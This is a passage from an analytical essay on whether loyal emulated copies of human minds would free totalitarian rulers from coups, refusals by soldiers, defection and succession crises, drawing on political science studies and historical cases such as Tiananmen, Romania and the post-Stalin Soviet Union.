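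Guarding against coups also makes a country worse at war. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Syria received several hundred new Soviet tanks and gave them to its most trusted formations, which it held in reserve, rather than to the divisions that would make the first assault. The Republican Guards then lost many of theirs in an isolated attack on the third day. Iraq's chief of staff in 1990 said that the Republican Guard invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. Powell (2017) adds that a ruler who fears a coup is reluctant to send his protective forces away from the capital, which makes it harder to deal with rebels elsewhere.

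Loyal copies would remove most of these disadvantages. The ruler could run as many guards from a saved state as his hardware allowed, so he would not have to recruit strangers when he ran out of relatives. He could merge the two armies, send the best tanks to the border, and leave the capital lightly guarded if a war required it. The captain's copies would also be loyal without further incentives, whereas the Iraqi regime had secured its secret policemen partly by involving them in so many crimes that they could not expect to survive its fall.

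A ruler served by loyal copies would still have some reason to keep separate security services. Quinlivan points out that a security service, unlike an army, which threatens a ruler by acting, can ruin him by doing nothing, and that competition between agencies keeps them busy. A devoted copy may not need competition to work hard. But separate agencies also catch each other's mistakes, and agencies staffed from one saved state would be worse at this and might turn disloyal together.

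### The army that can protect can also overthrow

Rival armies are one response to a general problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A ruler needs an army strong enough to defeat his enemies, but an army that strong can also overthrow him. Weakening it makes him safer from his generals but more vulnerable to everyone else. According to Svolik, soldiers who become indispensable also gain bargaining power. The Egyptian army came to run commercial enterprises, and the Honduran army won complete control over its own budget and leadership after bringing a president to power in 1954. Tunisia's Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, who had taken office in a coup, instead kept his army small and poorly equipped.

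Some regimes have escaped the dilemma without any new technology. Meng and Paine note in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability* that governments founded by victorious rebels tend to be extremely durable. During a long war, a rebel leader has to give his commanders real authority or he will lose battles. By the time they win, they have worked together for years, so they can believe each other's promises to share power. Mao's regime began this way.

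This kind of trust depends on people who fought together, and they grow old. It also depends on a bargain in which the commanders keep their share of power. A saved mind state might improve on it in both respects. A ruler who scanned his most devoted veteran in the year of victory could still start new copies of him fifty years later, and these copies would not ask for a share of power.

If the copies are loyal, the dilemma disappears, because making the army stronger no longer makes the ruler less safe. But it becomes much worse if they turn out to be disloyal, because a ruler who trusts his copies completely will drop precautions like Ben Ali's small army, which limited what a disloyal general could do to him. A mistake about the copies' loyalty would therefore harm the ruler more than a similar mistake has ever harmed a human dictator.

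### Loyal ministers and able ministers

Dictators are known for appointing mediocre people. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) offers an explanation in which this is a sensible choice. Plotters want the help of the vizier, or chief minister. An able vizier is better at judging which plotters are likely to win, which makes him more dangerous to employ. The following example is a simplified version with invented numbers.

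1. A plotter asks the vizier for help. Half of all plotters are strong and will succeed if he helps them. The other half are weak and will fail.
2. If the vizier refuses, he keeps a post that is worth 1 to him. If he joins a strong plotter, he gets 3. If he joins a weak one, the ruler survives and executes him, which counts as −5.
3. Suppose he thinks the plotter is strong with probability p. Joining is better than refusing if 3p − 5(1 − p) > 1, which means p > 0.75.
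4. A mediocre vizier can't tell strong plotters from weak ones. For him p is always 0.5, so he always refuses.
5. An able vizier judges plotters correctly 80 per cent of the time. When one looks strong to him, p is 0.8, and he joins.

The viziers are equally selfish, but the ruler is safer with the one who understands less. Harsher punishment helps only up to a point. If the vizier's loss from a failed plot rises from 5 to 50, he joins only if p exceeds about 0.96. But a vizier who is almost certain the plot will succeed has little to fear, because the ruler won't be there to punish him. Egorov and Sonin argue that this limits incentives in general, because every punishment depends on the dictator's survival.

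They find that weak and vulnerable rulers are especially likely to give up competence for safety. In the example, if only one plotter in 100 is strong, the able vizier should give even a plotter who looks promising about a 4 per cent chance of success, so he will refuse. A secure ruler can therefore appoint able ministers with less risk.

In an earlier working paper on the same model, Egorov and Sonin argue that a dictator can't commit to punishing failed plotters with anything less than death, and they see this as one reason why democracies have more talented people in government. In *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, Zakharov (2016) lets the subordinate choose how loyal to be, and that choice determines the dictator's chance of survival. A minister's outside options are whatever he could get elsewhere or under another ruler. A competent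 minister can usually hope that the next government will employ him, so he has less reason to keep the dictator in power than an incompetent one whom no other ruler would appoint.

The numbers in models like these should not be taken too literally. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of the vizier model's two inventors called it a "toy model", meaning that it gives a rough idea of how things work but is often impractical for precise forecasts.

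The trade-off exists because the vizier wants what the plotter can offer, but a loyal copy, in the sense used here, would not want it. If her gain from a successful plot is 0 instead of 3, she joins only if p is greater than 1.2, which is impossible for a probability. She can then use her skill at judging plotters to tell the ruler which ones to worry about. He could even staff a ministry with copies of a brilliant economist who is also devoted to him, though such people must be rare.

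Two difficulties remain. A brilliant candidate is better at noticing when she is being tested, so the ruler can be less sure of her loyalty. Copying would also give her very good prospects under any rival who took over, since the rival would have good reason to start another million copies of her. That would not tempt a truly loyal candidate, but it might tempt one who cares about her own future copies and has only pretended to care about the ruler.

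### Bad news that never arrives

Frightened subordinates also hide their discontent. Bove and Rivera quote the economist Ronald Wintrobe, who argues that repression makes people afraid to show that they dislike a dictator's policies. The dictator then can't tell how much support he really has, so he becomes afraid too. Bove and Rivera think that legislatures help dictators partly because powerful people reveal what they want and how dissatisfied they are in them.

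A copy of the captain would have less to fear from giving the ruler bad news, because she would have no career to protect and the government would delete her that evening whatever she reported. If the ruler doubted her account, he could start another copy from the same saved state, send her to the same province and compare the two reports. But the people the copies interviewed would be as frightened as ever, so much of what the copies honestly passed on would be false.

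She would also have to be someone who takes bad news seriously. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, after Stalin had spent months dismissing warnings that it would. Some of his intelligence officers knew what he believed and passed on reports of German preparations with the comment that the reports were probably disinformation. Braver officers would have helped, but many of the warnings did reach Stalin, and he had already decided that Hitler would not attack that year.

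An adviser chosen for devotion to Stalin might well have agreed with him sincerely rather than out of fear. The most devoted people tend to admire the ruler's judgement, and the examiners may strengthen this tendency if they discard candidates who argue. A copy of the ruler himself would be even less likely to disagree. Copies can be both loyal and competent, but a ruler who wants them to correct him has to select people who will disagree with him and still obey, and he has to tolerate their disagreement.

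### Did coups ever limit totalitarian rulers?

The totalitarian rulers whom the argument is mainly about did not fall to coups, and Caplan sees no serious threat to them from inside once they were in full control. This is a serious objection to premise 1, and Svolik's theory supports it. Svolik distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still threaten them, from established autocrats, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Established autocrats usually leave office for reasons other than a coup. A foreign occupation removed Saddam Hussein, a popular uprising removed Muammar Qaddafi, Stalin died of a stroke, and Fidel Castro retired after ruling Cuba for half a century.

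If Svolik is right, loyal copies would protect a totalitarian ruler from being overthrown by his subordinates, which is hardly a threat to him. They would be more useful to a general who took power recently and still fears a coup.

Svolik's distinction comes close to being true by definition. If we call a ruler established when his allies can't overthrow him, then allies will never overthrow an established ruler. To test the claim, we would have to identify established rulers beforehand, perhaps by whether they can dismiss any minister at will, and then see how they fared. Hitler could dismiss any minister at will, yet in July 1944 German officers planted a bomb that nearly killed him, and their fellow conspirators tried to take over Berlin. The plot failed within a day, but the conspirators were insiders with troops, so "no serious threat" seems a little too strong, at least for a ruler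 who is losing a war.

A better reply is that coups may determine who becomes an established autocrat. Stalin started as the first among equals. To get from there to unlimited power, a ruler has to take power from his allies again and again, and each time they may stop him. Svolik considers this path possible but unlikely, and expects personal autocracy to be rare. Suppose a ruler needs to win five such contests and has a 70 per cent chance in each. His chance of winning all five is 0.7⁵, or about 17 per cent. If using loyal copies as guards raised his chance in each contest to 95 per cent, he would win all five about 77 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since each victory probably makes the next one easier. But they suggest that copies could help many more rulers become established autocrats, even if they did nothing to make established autocrats more secure.

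The reply is plausible but hard to test, because nobody knows how many rulers would have become totalitarian if a coup had not stopped them. A ruler whose colleagues remove him early leaves little evidence of what he would have done later.

The threat can also return after an established ruler dies. In an Econlib post, Caplan noted that the Soviet Union greatly reduced its internal killing after Stalin's death. It also became possible to remove Stalin's successors. Khrushchev's colleagues forced him out eleven years after Stalin died, which nobody had managed to do to Stalin.

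Even a ruler who is never overthrown may badly damage his own regime to stay safe. Saddam executed most of his inner circle in 1979 and replaced them, and Stalin purged his senior officers between 1937 and 1939, shortly before he needed them to fight the Second World War. If coups rarely remove such rulers, this is partly because the rulers take such drastic measures to prevent them. Premise 1 is probably best read as a claim about this damage and about how rulers gain power, and only secondarily about how totalitarian rulers lose it.

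### Allies who see their replacements coming

A ruler who wants to staff his state with copies has to start with human allies in the posts that the copies will take. These allies can foresee that a successful trial of copies in the palace guard will lead to their own replacement. In Svolik's account, allies tolerate a ruler partly because he needs them and partly because they can threaten him. Being replaced by copies would remove both protections.

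Svolik's account suggests that a ruler's allies rebel only if they notice what he is doing, are strong enough to stop him, and think that waiting is worse than the risk of failure. To illustrate the last condition, suppose an ally's position is worth 10 to him, and he keeps it if a rebellion succeeds. If it fails, the ruler kills him, which he counts as −30. If the probability of success is p, rebelling is worth 10p − 30(1 − p), or 40p − 30.

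If the subordinate expects the ruler to take only a tenth of his position and then stop, waiting is worth 9, and he should rebel only if p is above 0.975. If he expects to lose his whole position but live quietly afterwards, waiting is worth 0, and he should rebel if p is above 0.75. If he expects the ruler to kill him, waiting is worth −30, and he should rebel if he has any chance of success.

The ruler would therefore do best to move slowly and promise everyone a comfortable retirement. He might introduce copies as clerks or accountants, put them in the guard later, and reassure each minister that his own department was safe. Syria's officer corps changed in roughly this way, although no single ruler planned it. According to Quinlivan, Kurdish officers lost their place because of a coup in 1954, and purges removed the Sunni officers after 1963. In 1966, Druze officers helped two Alawite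 generals take power. When a Druze officer then failed to win a leading position, Druze officers attempted their own coup, which failed and ended their prominence. The Isma'ilis lost their influence by 1969, and by 1970 the Alawites held nearly all the important posts. Each group might have had a better chance if it had acted while the others were still there to help.

Allies who look further ahead will be harder to reassure. Nobody can enforce a promise of retirement, and a ruler with a complete staff of loyal copies no longer needs to keep it. Today a dictator has some reason to let his retired ministers live, because murdering them would frighten the serving ones. That reason disappears once copies have replaced the serving ministers. The allies should therefore treat even a small first step as the start of losing everything, and act while p is still high.

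Research on purges gives some support to this reasoning. Bove and Rivera studied 114 autocracies between 1950 and 2004, which had 134 coups among them. They found that purges went with a higher risk of coups, after allowing for economic growth, protests, earlier coups, the size of the army and other factors. They suggest that a coup can be a last defence for insiders who think the ruler may purge them next. The evidence is imperfect because their purge figures come from events reported in the New York Times and include the jailing of opponents outside the regime. Rulers may also purge more when they have already heard of a plot, in which case the risk of a coup causes the purges.

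Whether the allies act in time would depend a good deal on whether they can see the ruler's preparations. A parallel army takes years to build, and everyone in the capital knows about it. But the ruler can test and store a saved state in one guarded building, then go from ten copies to ten thousand as fast as he can find computers to run them. The machines operated by emulated soldiers would be harder to hide. A ruling committee could make secret preparations more difficult by insisting on inspecting the computers, but its members would also need the power to remove the ruler if they found evidence against him.

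Svolik notes that even slight uncertainty about whether a rebellion would succeed weakens the allies' threat to launch one. Each ally may wait for someone else to move first, or for clearer proof of what the ruler intends. They will be too late once copies control the palace guard, the security services' communications and the troops nearest the capital. The other ministries might still be entirely human then, but their ministers would have no way to reach the ruler.

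## Soldiers, officials and citizens who refuse or leave

An officer can refuse an order without wanting to replace the ruler, or even wanting the ruler to lose power. On 18 May 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian's superiors ordered him to take the 38th Group Army into Beijing, where protesters had occupied Tiananmen Square. He said he would not lead it, but he telephoned the order to his political commissar and told his superiors that they could appoint him and also dismiss him. At the court-martial, his lawyer called this "passive non-execution" and contrasted it with obstructing the troops or inciting rebellion, according to the transcript in Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025).

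A ruler needs different defences against refusal than against a coup. Plotters have to communicate, but a person can refuse alone, and may not know that he will until the order comes. The ruler can easily replace one person who refuses, so refusal threatens him only when it spreads or when he has no replacement.

### Does a ruler need everyone's cooperation?

The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie argued in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and gets everything else from the people he oppresses. La Boétie thought the tyrant would fall if they stopped supporting him, even if they never attacked him. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of resistance on the same idea. He argued that a ruler's wealth, expert staff and even power to punish depend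 on obedience, and he catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action.

No ruler can police a city by himself, but he doesn't need every subject's cooperation. La Boétie partly saw this, since he described a pyramid in which five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred serve them, and six thousand serve the six hundred. If one farmer stops obeying, he will go to prison, and the ruler will hardly notice. The same could be true of a whole people if the ruler doesn't rely on them.

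The Indonesian government depended little on the people of East Timor, which it invaded in 1975. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) reports that by 1980 the Indonesian campaign had destroyed the armed resistance and killed nearly a third of the population. After Indonesian troops killed more than 200 people in a peaceful funeral procession in 1991, the resistance's leaders decided that they had to bring Indonesians into the struggle. Timorese activists learned Indonesian, studied at Indonesian universities and protested in Indonesian streets alongside local opponents of President Suharto. The Timorese got a referendum on independence in 1999, the year after Suharto fell. They had needed help from foreign governments and from Indonesians, on whom the government did depend.

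A dictator who governed through copies might need his human subjects about as little as Suharto needed the Timorese.

### What armies do when the police have failed

Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer (2018), in *Mass Protests and the Military*, studied the "dictator's endgame", in which a mostly peaceful mass movement demands that the dictator go, the police can't contain it, and he needs the army to survive. They started from 79 nonviolent campaigns for a change of leader or regime between 1946 and 2014. They dropped those that had met little repression, because they assumed that a ruler calls in the army only after the police have failed. That left 40 cases, which they sorted by the army's first response. A "loyalty shift" means that the army declined to use large-scale force, either by staying in barracks or by openly supporting the protesters.

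| The army's response | Cases | Ruler gone within a year | Transition to democracy within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale force against the protesters | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Loyalty shift | 15 | 13 | 12 |
| Coup | 6 | 6 | 2 |

An obedient army did not reliably save the ruler. Of the nineteen rulers whose troops attacked the protesters, twelve fell anyway, most often because of pressure from inside the regime. After Polish forces crushed a shipyard workers' uprising in 1970, for example, the party leader's own colleagues pushed him out. The army's choice seems to matter more for the system of government than for the ruler's own survival, since a transition to democracy followed most of the cases in which the army shifted its loyalty but only about a quarter of the crackdowns. A ruler who wants his regime to outlast him should therefore worry about refusal even if it adds only modestly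 to his personal risk.

Stephan and Chenoweth studied 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, including campaigns against foreign occupation. They recorded a defection only if the security forces' execution of orders broke down on a large scale. In their analysis of 94 nonviolent campaigns, defections made success "forty-six times more likely". This figure refers to the odds of success, meaning the ratio of success to failure, rather than the probability. Ignoring partial successes, if a campaign without defections had a 20 per cent chance of success, its odds would be 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 46 gives 11.5 to 1, or a 92 per cent chance, which is less than five times as high.

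Stephan and Chenoweth also warn that their data don't establish what caused what. They counted any defection up to the end of a campaign, so some soldiers may have changed sides because the protesters were already winning. The data probably omit many movements that police crushed at the start. Defections occurred in only about 52 per cent of successful nonviolent campaigns. They suggest that in many of the European revolutions of 1989, officials and other civilians may have withdrawn their support where the security forces did not.

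Neither study offers much evidence about totalitarian rule at its height. The forty endgames include none in the Soviet Union, North Korea or China under Mao. They do include several communist governments, but mostly in the late 1980s, when few of their officials still believed in communism. Refusal seems to have brought down totalitarian regimes that had already weakened, but there is little sign that it restrained them earlier. This may be because their police kept crowds from forming, so the regimes never had to test whether soldiers would shoot.

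### Beijing and Bucharest in 1989

Xu came to the meeting on 18 May from hospital. His superiors wanted 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles in Beijing by the 20th. He asked what weapons the soldiers would carry and learned that these included heavy machine guns. He testified that he then told his superiors this was a political movement and the leadership should handle it by political means. If force was necessary, he said, the police should be enough, and the army could wait in the suburbs as a deterrent. He argued that there were no clear lines as in a battle, because good and bad people were mixed together. He admitted telling his superiors that carrying out such a task might make a man a "sinner of history".

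They replaced him, and the 38th Group Army went into Beijing without him. Croissant and colleagues mention isolated reports of soldiers fraternising with demonstrators, but no whole unit joined them, and in early June the army killed hundreds of unarmed people. Xu Feng, who commanded a division of the 39th Group Army, reportedly resisted more quietly, by keeping it in the eastern suburbs and pretending that his radio was broken. His division avoided violent confrontation but didn't stop the other units.

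The leadership seems to have feared Xu Qinxian's example more than the loss of one general. *army discord*, a post on the MCLC academic mailing list, carries a press report that draws on an internal army history. According to the report, rumours spread among the soldiers that the 38th Army's officers had resigned en masse and that the whole army had refused to enter the city. To counter them, the authorities assembled the 38th's officers to condemn their former commander. Liu Jianguo, a former army driver, recalled in Radio Free Asia's *Former PLA Military Driver Recalls 38th Army Commander's Massacre Rebellion* that other army chiefs were annoyed with Xu because they expected to be implicated in any investigation. He also said the 38th's new leaders carried out their orders "with particular resolve". If he is right, the refusal may have made that army more violent, because its new commanders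 had to prove themselves.

Romania's army obeyed at first. On 17 December 1989, troops fired on crowds in Timișoara after the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, berated his ministers for not using live ammunition. Three days later, with the city's factories on strike, soldiers withdrew from the centre. On the 21st, a crowd in Bucharest booed Ceaușescu during a speech on live television, and that night his forces killed protesters in the capital. The next morning the defence minister, Vasile Milea, died of a gunshot wound. The government announced that he was a traitor who had killed himself, but many soldiers believed Ceaușescu had him killed for refusing to have people shot. Milea's replacement, Victor Stănculescu, sent the troops back to barracks and encouraged Ceaușescu to leave by helicopter. Soldiers shot Ceaușescu and his wife on the 25th after a brief trial. More than a thousand people died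 in all, most of them in the confused fighting after he fled.

Croissant and colleagues list Romania as a loyalty shift, but that label leaves out the fact that troops had been killing people for the same ruler five days earlier. The soldiers probably switched because they had changed their minds about what other soldiers would do and who was going to win.

The Chinese leadership had more than two weeks between Xu's refusal and the massacre, and other armies to call on. It used the time to find new commanders and discipline the officers. Ceaușescu had a few hours, and the man he chose as a replacement also turned against him. Many of the Romanian soldiers who went back to barracks that morning were following orders, so a ruler has reason to want loyal copies in the ministry as well as in the ranks.

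### How one refusal leads to another

A soldier who sees someone else refuse learns that he isn't the only one with doubts. He is also less likely to be punished if he refuses too, because a government can shoot one mutineer but not half its army. And he may start to think that the regime will fall and that he could then stand trial for having fired.

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how such motives can combine. Suppose ten commanders receive an order to fire. The first will refuse whatever the others do, the second will refuse if he sees one refusal, the third if he sees two, and so on up to the tenth, who needs to see nine. The first refuses, so the second does too, and eventually all ten refuse. If the second commander instead needs to see two refusals, the first still refuses, but the others see only one refusal and obey. In private interviews, the ten commanders would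 give nearly the same answers in both cases, so neither the ruler nor his opponents could easily predict the outcome.

Officers also have to know about a refusal to be encouraged by it. A commander who refuses an order by claiming his radio failed encourages no one else, while a general whose refusal becomes gossip among soldiers may encourage more people than he meant to. This is probably why the Chinese authorities publicly condemned Xu even though they had already replaced him.

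### What copies would change

Copies of the police captain would all need to see nearly the same number of others refuse before refusing themselves. If that number were five, none would go first. If it were zero, they would all refuse at once. Either way, the copies would lack the range of attitudes that lets a single dissenter start a chain of refusals. The examiners could also measure this number in advance by showing one copy a report of a single refusal and another a report of ten, and seeing when she wavers.

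Her doubts would also have less time to spread. Officers who eat together for years can work out which of their colleagues are unhappy. A copy that the government resets every evening remembers none of the previous day's conversations, so a loss of confidence that would normally be slow and private would have to happen within a single shift.

Human generals can also bargain during such a crisis. In a project summary from GIGA, a German research institute, Croissant and colleagues argue that dictators fall because they fail to promise their generals credible rewards and threaten them with severe enough penalties. A loyal copy needs neither rewards nor threats. She also will not live to stand trial, so news that the regime is losing gives her no selfish reason to change sides.

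Copies would have no relatives in the crowd, but this may matter less than dictators evidently think. Many dictators recruit soldiers from a minority or a distant province. In Bahrain in 2011, a largely Sunni force, including many foreigners, put down mainly Shia protesters. Among the forty endgames, armies with such hand-picked loyalists attacked the protesters in 11 of 17 cases, and the other armies did so in 8 of 23. The difference may have more to do with the officers' dependence on the ruler than with their distance from the crowd. In 15 of the 19 crackdowns, the protesters were a diverse group who resembled the soldiers fairly closely. Such resemblance was also common when the army defected, so it predicts little.

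Rival armies, the usual protection against coups, don't seem to make the regular army more likely to defend a dictator. The army defended 12 of the 28 dictators who had a separate force to watch or balance it, and 7 of the 12 who had none. The numbers are small and the two groups may differ in other ways, but Croissant and colleagues suggest that such arrangements cause resentment. A ruler with loyal copies wouldn't need a protection against coups that made soldiers more likely to refuse.

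The number of copies might matter more than any of this. Even if Shulman's figure of one copy for every other resident means only one for every two people, that is 25 times the highest ratio of security forces to residents that Quinlivan gives for Northern Ireland during the conflict. Most of these copies would read messages and watch cameras, so a ruler could probably break up a protest while only a few people were planning it. Soldiers might then never have to decide whether to fire on a crowd of a hundred thousand.

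Strikes would also lose much of their force. A strike can hurt a government only if the government needs what the strikers produce. Shulman expected emulations to do almost any mental work more cheaply than humans, and if machines could do the physical work too, the ruler could wait out a general strike. He would also have less reason to keep the strikers fed. In the early years, though, humans would still maintain the power stations and build the computers that run the copies, and a strike by a few thousand of these workers might be more dangerous to the ruler than any previous strike.

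### A mind without pity

An emulation of a kind person is also kind, so if the captain would be unable to fire on a crowd with children in it, each of her copies would be too. Long service does not reliably show who would obey such an order. Xu had joined the army in 1950 and earned merits in nearly forty years of service, and his superiors had trusted him with one of China's elite armies. Copies of him made early in 1989 would have had excellent records, but ten thousand of them might all have refused the order he refused in May.

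The examiners could stage the scene in advance and reject any candidate who refused to fire. But a candidate who fires because she feels no pity may be a bad choice for other reasons. Psychologists associate severe callousness with deceitfulness and unreliability, and a person who cares about nobody is unlikely to care much about the president. She might also be a poor interrogator or teacher, because both jobs involve noticing what other people feel. The government could use different originals for different posts, but many posts in a totalitarian state require cruelty, including that of the clerk who lists the people to arrest.

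This is a difficulty for the ruler, though probably a smaller one than it looks. Most of those who carried out the mass killings of the twentieth century were not unusually callous. Their governments taught them that the victims were enemies, divided up the work and kept many of them away from the bodies. It would be easier to do this to a copy, who sees only what the government sends her. She might steer a machine through a street while her screen shows armed men where there are families. A copy who is shown a false picture of the street will make mistakes there, and one who discovers the deception may stop believing anything her superiors tell her. But a ruler who needs her for only one afternoon may accept those risks.

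### Flight and the smuggled copy

People can also refuse by leaving. East Germany lost about 2.7 million people to the West between 1949 and 1961, many of them young and well trained, and its hospitals lost doctors. The government stopped most of this by building the Berlin Wall in August 1961. When Hungary opened its border with Austria in September 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left by that route, and growing numbers of those who stayed joined protests. Party leaders forced out Erich Honecker in October, and the army stayed in its barracks.

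The Wall was less effective against people with special access. Werner Stiller, an officer in East Germany's foreign intelligence service, crossed to West Berlin in January 1979 with a large collection of secret documents, which helped Western services catch a number of agents. He also identified the head of his service, Markus Wolf, in a photograph. Until then, Western intelligence had not known what Wolf looked like.

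A copy of the captain would find it much harder to escape. She operates only on hardware, which the government owns, so someone would have to carry her files out of the building or send them over a network. The ruler also wouldn't lose her labour if she left, since he could start another copy in the same post a minute later.

Her knowledge would be a far bigger loss. Stiller's questioners had to rely on his memory and honesty, and could not start again if he took offence. An enemy with the captain's saved state could start again as often as the ruler's examiners had, until he found a bribe or a threat that worked. He would then know how to approach every copy still in service. After Stiller defected, East Germany could recall agents and change its procedures. The ruler could change his passwords but not the captain's character, so he would have to withdraw all her copies and find somebody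 else to replace them.

A smuggled copy's loyalty would give the ruler little protection, because she wouldn't have to know that she had been smuggled out. The enemy could run her in a simulation of her own headquarters, with an actor playing her commanding officer, and she would report to him as she did every evening. The smuggler wouldn't need a political motive either. Shulman expected the incentives to pirate emulations to be greater than for any software today, since their labour would make up so much of the cost of doing business. A technician who wanted only to sell a hard-working employee abroad could accidentally hand over the mind from which the ruler's whole police force was copied.

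## The death of the ruler and the choice of a successor

Even a ruler who survives every plot and mutiny eventually dies. His death ends his tenure (his own time in power) but not necessarily the regime (the group that holds power and the rules by which it governs). When President Sékou Touré of Guinea died of a heart attack in 1984, the army seized power before his party had settled on a successor, then disbanded the party and abolished the constitution. A regime can also survive but stop being totalitarian, if the new leaders keep their offices and stop trying to remake their subjects. The Soviet Communist Party governed for another 38 years after Stalin's death, but it never again killed its own citizens on the scale he had.

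In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz distinguish the fall of a leader from the fall of a regime in their data on 280 autocratic regimes. When an autocrat loses power, democrats may replace his group, a different group may set up a new autocracy, or one of his own people may take over. Under this scheme, Stalin's death counts only as one insider replacing another. The scheme doesn't record how much milder the new insider was, which is what Caplan cares about most.

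### How succession softened Soviet and Chinese rule

In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Caplan argues that succession ended totalitarian rule in both the Soviet Union and China. Khrushchev won the contest among leading communists to succeed Stalin. He kept the basic structure of the state, but he released most of the slave labourers, readmitted many of Stalin's victims to the party and let the anti-Stalinist writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn publish. Party members at home and abroad were demoralised because the party now regarded Stalin as a tyrant. The colleagues who removed Khrushchev in 1964 stopped public discussion of the party's "mistakes" but did not bring back mass murder or large-scale slave labour.

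As these men aged, it became hard to find a reliable veteran of Stalin's time to lead them. Three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, then appointed the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev, who lost control of his moderate reforms. The communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. China changed faster after Mao died in 1976. Within a few years, Deng had reduced the place of ideology in daily life and effectively returned farming to private hands.

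Caplan thinks these systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems did not work, as many people believe. He argues that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. The main danger to such a regime is therefore a party member who has privately stopped believing and rises to the top. Caplan thinks a harder line could have kept such people out of power. The Politburo could have considered only hardliners in 1985, and Mao could have killed everyone he suspected of capitalist leanings, including Deng, whom he twice removed from office but let live.

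Caplan admits that Khrushchev's turn against Stalinism was perhaps unforeseeable. Khrushchev had helped to carry out Stalin's purges in Moscow and Ukraine, so a committee looking for a hardliner in 1953 might well have picked him. Albania's dictator, Enver Hoxha, took something like the harder line. He purged his party repeatedly, isolated the country almost completely, and chose his own successor, Ramiz Alia. Alia kept most of the system going after Hoxha died in 1985, but the communists lost power in 1992. Albania is weak evidence against Caplan, since its communists fell in the same wave as the rest of Eastern Europe's.

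Caplan later explained the mildness of successors differently, in *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6* on Bet On It. Revolutions bring "bloodthirsty risk-taking true believers" to power, but a stable regime attracts cautious opportunists, who greatly outnumber the believers after two generations. Caplan thinks Gorbachev was one of these opportunists. By the time Gorbachev realised what he had started, only mass murder could have kept him in power, and he was too squeamish for that. A reader Caplan quotes adds that a ruthless founder gets rid of anyone nearly as ruthless as himself, so nobody like him is left when he dies.

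If this is right, the harder line would have been difficult to follow, because a committee of opportunists would have had to put a fanatic in charge of themselves, knowing what Stalin had done to his colleagues. They might prefer a hidden sceptic, and a machine that identified one would then help him get the job.

A regime can also become harsher again under the same party. In a Kellogg Institute interview, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that China is now closer to totalitarian than to authoritarian rule. If he is right, Deng's reforms only interrupted totalitarian rule in China.

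### What usually happens when a dictator dies

Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's *When Dictators Die* (2016) examined all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012, and concluded that such deaths rarely lead to a change of regime. According to their summary, Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* (2016), the regime was still in place a year later in 87 per cent of cases and five years later in 76 per cent. After other kinds of exit, such as coups, revolts and term limits, the figures were 43 and 32 per cent. Another article by the pair, Madan's *Death of a dictator never ushers in democracy*, puts survival at 92 per cent but gives no period. A survival rate of about nine in ten is therefore a fair estimate for the first year but too high for the first five.

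Kendall-Taylor and Frantz explain that the officials around a dying ruler have chosen to support him and have privileges to protect, so they agree on a successor rather than fight. Collapse is more likely where the ruler has built no strong party or army that could manage the handover. These highly personal dictatorships collapsed in 22 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent for other dictatorships.

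These figures don't contradict Caplan, because they measure whether the regime survived. By that measure, the successions after Stalin and Mao count as successes, since each country's communist party still ruled five years later.

Coups and revolts are also a poor comparison for a natural death, since they usually happen to regimes already in trouble. A ruler considering immortality would want to compare what happens after his death with what would have happened had he lived. *Hit or Miss?* (2009), by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken, comes closer to this comparison. It examines assassination attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, comparing countries where the leader died with those where he survived. Whether a bullet kills is largely a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be similar. A transition to democracy was about 13 percentage points more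 likely after a successful attempt on an autocrat than after a failed one.

This study also measures a change of regime, and some of the difference may come from rulers who survived and then cracked down. Still, it suggests that one man's survival can matter a lot to his regime. Natural deaths may look harmless partly because they are rarely a surprise, and the officials around a slowly dying ruler have months to agree on a successor.

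### An heir who can afford to wait

A ruler could make the succession safer by naming an heir well in advance, but most autocrats avoid this. Kokkonen and Sundell (2014), in *Delivering Stability*, describe the dilemma. Without an heir, officials can't count on anyone to reward their loyalty after the ruler dies, so they start preparing for a fight over the succession as he ages. But an heir gains from the ruler's death and can build up a following while he waits. The political scientist John Herz named this the crown-prince problem in 1952.

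*After Putin* (Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, 2022) gives a recent example from Kazakhstan. In 2019, after 29 years as president, Nursultan Nazarbayev handed the office to his chosen successor, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, but kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. When protests broke out in January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested his allies. An heir can also provoke other people to act against the ruler, as in Zimbabwe, where the army removed Robert Mugabe when he seemed to be preparing his wife to succeed him.

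The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that a ruler should choose his son, because a much younger man can afford to wait. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose the ruler has T years left, the heir is d years younger, and both will live to the same age. An heir who waits will rule for d years. If he seizes power today he will rule for d + T years, and if he fails the ruler will execute him. If he cares only about his years in power, he should try when his chance of success, p, satisfies

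p × (d + T) > d, or p > d / (d + T).

With T = 20, an heir who is 22 years younger should try only if his chance of success is above 52 per cent. If he is only 10 years younger, 33 per cent is enough.

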